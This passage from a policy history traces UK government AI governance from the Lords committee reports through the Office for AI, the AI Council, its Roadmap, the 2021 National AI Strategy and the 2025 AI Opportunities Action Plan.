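The select committee's work ended with its report, but in 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's committees, used a new procedure to bring members back to check on progress. It published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December that year. In UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), Clement-Jones praised ministers for setting up a range of advisory bodies, but said better coordination "must start at the top".

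The follow-up report called for a Cabinet committee, whose first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. The strategy would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient. The report argued that the government should move from debating ethical principles to putting them into practice. It recommended that the Centre publish national standards, with one framework for developing AI and another for using it. It still opposed cross-sector regulation, but asked the Information Commissioner's Office to train other regulators by July 2021.

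Ministers replied on 22 February 2021 (UK Parliament, *Government response to AI in the UK*, 2021). The month before, the AI Council had published its AI Roadmap, which also called for a national strategy. Ministers said they were considering one, and that it would look at governance, including Cabinet committees (UK Government, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Meanwhile, they kept AI policy split between DCMS and BEIS. They made no promise about standards because they were still deciding what the Centre should do. They passed the training proposal to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations.

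Slaughter and May's *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy* described ministers as positive but mostly pointing to existing initiatives. That seems right, although ministers were also open to a strategy, which they published seven months later.

### Clement-Jones's later verdict

Clement-Jones (2022) looked back on both reports in a Lords debate that May, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*. Ministers had not created the Cabinet committee, but they had published a strategy whose objectives he thought were "absolutely spot on". He called the evidence of success "clearly mixed". He said data trusts had made too little progress, and although public bodies had a new standard for disclosing their use of algorithms, he could see nothing that made them comply. He still wanted coordination at the highest level of government.

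He had also begun to change his mind about regulation. He now thought that some rules, particularly on accountability and transparency, should apply across all sectors.

Clement-Jones (2026) went much further in *AI Systems*, a debate on 8 January 2026, calling for binding legislation before superintelligence arrives. He asked the minister, Lord Leong, whether regulating AI by sector gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Three weeks later Clement-Jones argued that sector-by-sector rules could not control something more intelligent than the regulator. He complained that ministers had promised in July 2024 to bring in binding regulation but had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law. A minister had told the Lords in July 2025 that consultation on legislation was under way, according to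 Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Clement-Jones declares a professional interest, as he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy and regulation. Others in Parliament want a law too. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who also sat on the 2018 committee, called for a cross-sector AI bill in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights went further and asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

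Ministers have stayed closer to the committee's 2018 position than Clement-Jones and Holmes have. On 23 June 2026, Clement-Jones said in the Lords that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed" and asked whether the UK should champion binding international obligations (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that UK regulation was still largely sector-based.

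## The Office for AI and the AI Council

In November 2017 ministers announced three new bodies for AI, and the Lords committee worried that people would not know which one to ask for what. The bodies differed mainly in their membership and in how much they could decide.

| Body | Who belonged to it | Whom it answered to | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | Civil servants | Ministers in DCMS and BEIS | How to carry out the Sector Deal and measure progress |
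| AI Council | Outside experts, as volunteers | The secretaries of state of both departments | Its own priorities and advice |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) | Staff and a board of outside experts | DCMS | Its advice on the ethical use of data and AI |

None of these bodies could make rules for companies. The UK government said the CDEI's role was to advise ministers and existing regulators. The CDEI had its own chair, Roger Taylor. Dame Patricia Hodgson, also from the CDEI, sat on the AI Council.

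### A unit with two owners

DCMS and BEIS shared the Office for AI, probably because each was already in charge of part of the subject. The *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* of the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence records that one minister from each department, Hancock and Lord Henley, gave the government's evidence. A joint unit gave companies and universities one team to deal with and made it harder for the two departments to write separate AI policies.

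The drawback was that nobody was clearly responsible for AI. The programme for Westminster eForum's November 2019 seminar, *The UK's artificial intelligence sector*, lists two directors with the Office for AI in their job titles, Gila Sacks at DCMS and Rannia Leontaridi at BEIS. When the AI Council met in March 2020, a junior minister from each department explained that department's priorities. The minutes record that members wanted a strong government vision for AI, backed by funding, and wanted departments to align their work.

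The Office had a single head below the two directors. Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that the departments offered £65,000 to £80,000 for the post and graded it as deputy director, the lowest rank of the senior civil service. A deputy director could coordinate other departments but had little power to overrule them.

Sana Khareghani was appointed to lead the Office for AI in May 2018, according to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018). She had been a software engineer and a management consultant, and was still in charge when the national strategy came out in 2021. Her team appears to have been small. Ten of its officials joined the AI Council's June 2020 meeting.

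Ministers also appointed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, as adviser to the Office. Two others from DeepMind sat on the Council. Mustafa Suleyman was among its first members, and Lila Ibrahim joined in 2021. Officials needed that kind of expertise, but the appointments gave one company unusually good access to the people writing AI policy.

### What the Council could do

Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology company CogX, chaired the Council and was the government's "business champion" for AI. Hall was the government's "skills champion". The minutes of the Council's first meeting, on 9 September 2019, list 22 members. Most worked for companies or universities, including Microsoft, Mastercard, Ocado and Imperial College London. Others came from public bodies such as the BBC and the Alan Turing Institute. None came from a trade union or a consumer group, although the Council's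 job included advising on the use of AI "for the betterment of society".

On paper, the Sector Deal gave the AI Council real authority. The Council would "drive action" and "oversee implementation of the deal", and the Office for AI would report to it regularly. But the deal also put the Office in charge of overseeing implementation, which meant that there were two overseers and that the Office was checking its own work.

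Ministers planned the AI Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but by the time it met, the AI Sector Deal was more than 16 months old. At that meeting, members approved terms of reference that do not mention overseeing the deal. The terms describe the Council as a "non-statutory expert committee", meaning that no law set it up or gave it powers. Members would exchange ideas with government, advise on priorities, watch for new technology and work on public perceptions of AI. They would give about two days a quarter, and civil servants from the Office for AI would organise their meetings. The Council's only leverage was that departments had to answer its recommendations by the following meeting.

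The minutes are consistent with these weaker terms. At the first meeting, members chose three themes (data, skills and the public's view of AI) and agreed to apply all three to health because the government was keen on it. They then formed working groups, one of which worked with the Open Data Institute to survey real examples of data sharing and found that the replies "largely reflected existing research". The Council also published a report with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on three legal mechanisms for looking after shared data. The report continued some of the thinking behind data trusts but did not produce a working trust.

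The minutes of seven meetings between September 2019 and September 2021 include no agenda item for checking the deal's programmes against their targets. At the last meeting, members noted "the completion of commitments made in the 2018 AI Sector Deal", yet the industry-funded Master's had fallen far short of its target and nobody had taken the data trust pilots further. The minutes show little sign of oversight, but they are summaries that don't name speakers, so members may have asked harder questions than they suggest.

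### The AI Roadmap

The Council had more influence when it stopped responding to the government's plans and wrote its own. In June 2020 officials asked members for their views on a new research strategy. Members also discussed a parliamentary inquiry into a proposed research agency, and the recovery from the pandemic. The Council's minutes for that month show that members concluded each time that they could not advise on these plans without a view of what the UK should do about AI as a whole. They decided to write one, with a "roadmap" of what it would require.

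The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* was published on 6 January 2021 and drew on more than 100 experts besides the Council's members. It was formally independent, but in June 2020 officials had reminded members that ministers cared about jobs, growth and "levelling up", the policy of helping poorer regions catch up. The Roadmap mentions levelling up. According to the Council's minutes, an official from the Prime Minister's office attended in September 2020, when members discussed how to give the document the most effect.

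The Roadmap's 16 recommendations fall under four pillars:

- **Research, development and innovation.** The government should increase public investment, fund ambitious "moonshot" projects that use AI, and make the Alan Turing Institute truly national.
- **Skills and diversity.** It should commit to ten years of funding for fellowships, PhDs, Master's courses and apprenticeships, track diversity closely, and aim for everyone to understand the basics of AI and data.
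- **Data, infrastructure and public trust.** It should make data easier to share safely, lead on standards for governing it, and let the public scrutinise automated decisions.
- **National, cross-sector adoption.** It should help companies and public services to buy and use AI well, support start-ups, and apply AI to health, defence and cutting carbon emissions.

Much of the Roadmap called for the government to "double down" on the best of its existing investments, and the Council described it as building on the Hall–Pesenti review. The Council was more critical of the Turing Institute, whose membership model in effect excluded excellent research teams elsewhere in the UK. It proposed that the institute become the headquarters of a network of regional centres.

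The main weakness of the AI Council's AI Roadmap is that it does not rank its recommendations. The Council admitted that the government could not do everything at once, and said this was why the country needed a national strategy, in which ministers would set priorities and a timetable. It also cited competition, noting that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its AI strategy up to 2025 and that Scotland had started on its own strategy.

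### Whether the UK already had a strategy

In the 2018 Sector Deal, ministers promised that the Office for AI would work with the AI Council to "create and deliver the AI strategy", which suggests that the UK didn't have one yet. But some people thought the deal was the strategy. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it the country's "national AI strategy", and British officials encouraged the idea by describing the Office as responsible for "overseeing implementation of the UK's AI strategy".

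The deal had aims, money and named programmes, and it served the AI industry much as a strategy would. But it contained little on regulation or defence and did not rank its commitments. The UK is better described as having had an industrial programme for AI from 2018 and a national strategy from 2021. The Office took more than three years to produce the document that the deal had promised, and did so only after the Council had publicly asked for one.

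### From the Roadmap to the strategy

On 22 February 2021 ministers told the Lords that they were considering a strategy. Seventeen days later, on 11 March, Oliver Dowden, the secretary of state for DCMS, confirmed at an AI Council meeting that the government would publish one that year, according to the Council's March 2021 minutes.

The UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* set three aims for the National AI Strategy: economic growth through widespread use of AI, ethical and trustworthy development, and resilience through skills and research. Ministers promised to build on the Sector Deal but only to "consider" the Roadmap. Dowden had announced the strategy as one of DCMS's ten priorities for technology.

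The Office presented an outline of its vision and priorities at that March meeting, so drafting had begun before the Council consulted anyone about it. Council members then ran a series of round tables. Over the summer, the Council and the Turing Institute surveyed people who worked in or around AI and received more than 400 replies. Of the respondents, 81% saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent in the UK, and only 18% thought the existing workforce had enough training in AI. The respondents mostly stood to gain from more spending on AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public wanted.

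On 9 September 2021 officials showed members the strategy's main pillars and planned actions. The survey's results had come out earlier that week, too late to change the strategy much, although officials may have seen them sooner. The government published the strategy on 22 September.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan with three pillars: investing in what AI developers need, spreading the benefits to all sectors and regions, and governing AI well. Most obviously, it continues earlier skills programmes: the Turing AI Fellowships, the doctoral centres, the conversion courses and even the struggling industry-funded Master's. It also keeps Hall and Pesenti's list of what an AI industry needs and adds finance. Its ten-year horizon and emphasis on adoption across the economy match the AI Council's Roadmap.

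Regulation got much more attention than before. The Hall–Pesenti review had recommended no new rules, but ministers now promised to publish a white paper on governing AI within six months, though it took 18. They also promised a review of the country's computing needs.

The strategy's treatment of long-term risk was a bigger change. Ministers promised to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) and to set up teams to watch for developments in AI safety. Three years earlier, the Lords committee had treated superintelligence as a distraction. In 2021 ministers still put the effects of existing systems first, but they were right to prepare for more advanced ones too.

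They also promised to "renew and strengthen the role of the AI Council" so that it could guide the strategy's delivery.

### How the bodies ended

The Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, 21 months after that promise. By then Rishi Sunak's government had moved AI policy into a new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the minutes, a DSIT director said the department wanted a "more flexible structure", in which experts from across technology would advise on particular issues when asked. Ministers invited the Council's members to become such advisers.

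The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a statement of 7 July, explained that members' terms were ending and cited the rule that they would serve for up to three years. This explanation is incomplete, because the rules allowed a second term, two members had joined only in 2021, and ministers could have appointed new people. A later ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gives the better reason that DSIT wanted advice from a more diverse group.

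The CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on the minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021). The UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page records that the Office became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate but gives no date. On 17 October 2023 Hall told a Lords committee that the Office still existed, though she warned that she was no longer getting regular updates. At the final session of the same inquiry, a DSIT official gave his post as deputy director in the "AI policy directorate", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The change therefore probably came around the end of 2023.

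In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Hall was asked about the 2021 strategy and replied, "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy." She thought she was still the national skills champion, but nobody had told her whether she was. She believed the strategy's aims remained sound, but that the government was neglecting skills, education and industry's use of AI because it was preoccupied with the safety of the most advanced models. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation agency Digital Catapult, said officials had left other work to prepare for the AI summit at Bletchley Park.

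Her answer is strong evidence that ministers had stopped talking to one of their main advisers, but weaker evidence that the strategy had stopped working. Hall said that UKRI was still funding research and doctoral centres, and Silver described a continuing programme to help industry adopt AI. Hall also had an interest in the matter, as a former member of the Council who wanted a new one to hold "the Government's feet to the fire".

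The government argued that AI had changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ministers had since set up the Foundation Model Taskforce to work on safety and research. They had good reason to. Hall assured the committee that AI would not wipe out humanity "in our lifetimes", which was far more confidence than anyone could justify. But ministers could have responded to advanced AI without closing the Council, the only outside body that advised on the whole of AI policy. The taskforce had a narrower job, and advisers whom officials consult one at a time can't easily agree on a criticism and publish it together, as the Council had done with the Roadmap.

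### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers again asked an outsider, the technology investor Matt Clifford, for advice on AI. Keir Starmer's government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. It made 50 recommendations, compared with Hall and Pesenti's 18. The government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* then announced that he would help carry out the plan, with a team across the Prime Minister's office and DSIT. This gave him a more direct route to the Prime Minister than the AI Council had had.

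A year later the government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions (the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report). As with the Sector Deal, this was the government's assessment of its own progress. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic lists five "AI Growth Zones" and £68 billion of investment that companies had pledged but not necessarily spent. The country's AI computing capacity had risen tenfold in a year, from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), but was still only 5% of the target for 2030.

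Regulation was the weakest area. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and Hersey's *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (2026) also reported the least progress there. The government was still working with regulators on "sandboxes", which let companies test products under supervision.

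In July 2026 ministers rearranged the departments again. They abolished DSIT and divided its work between DCMS, the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI in both the new department and the Cabinet Office. He works with a new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, who briefed the AI Council in 2021 as the government's chief scientific adviser. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan says AI is now "at the UK Cabinet's table". The Lords committee had asked for a responsible Cabinet minister eight years earlier.
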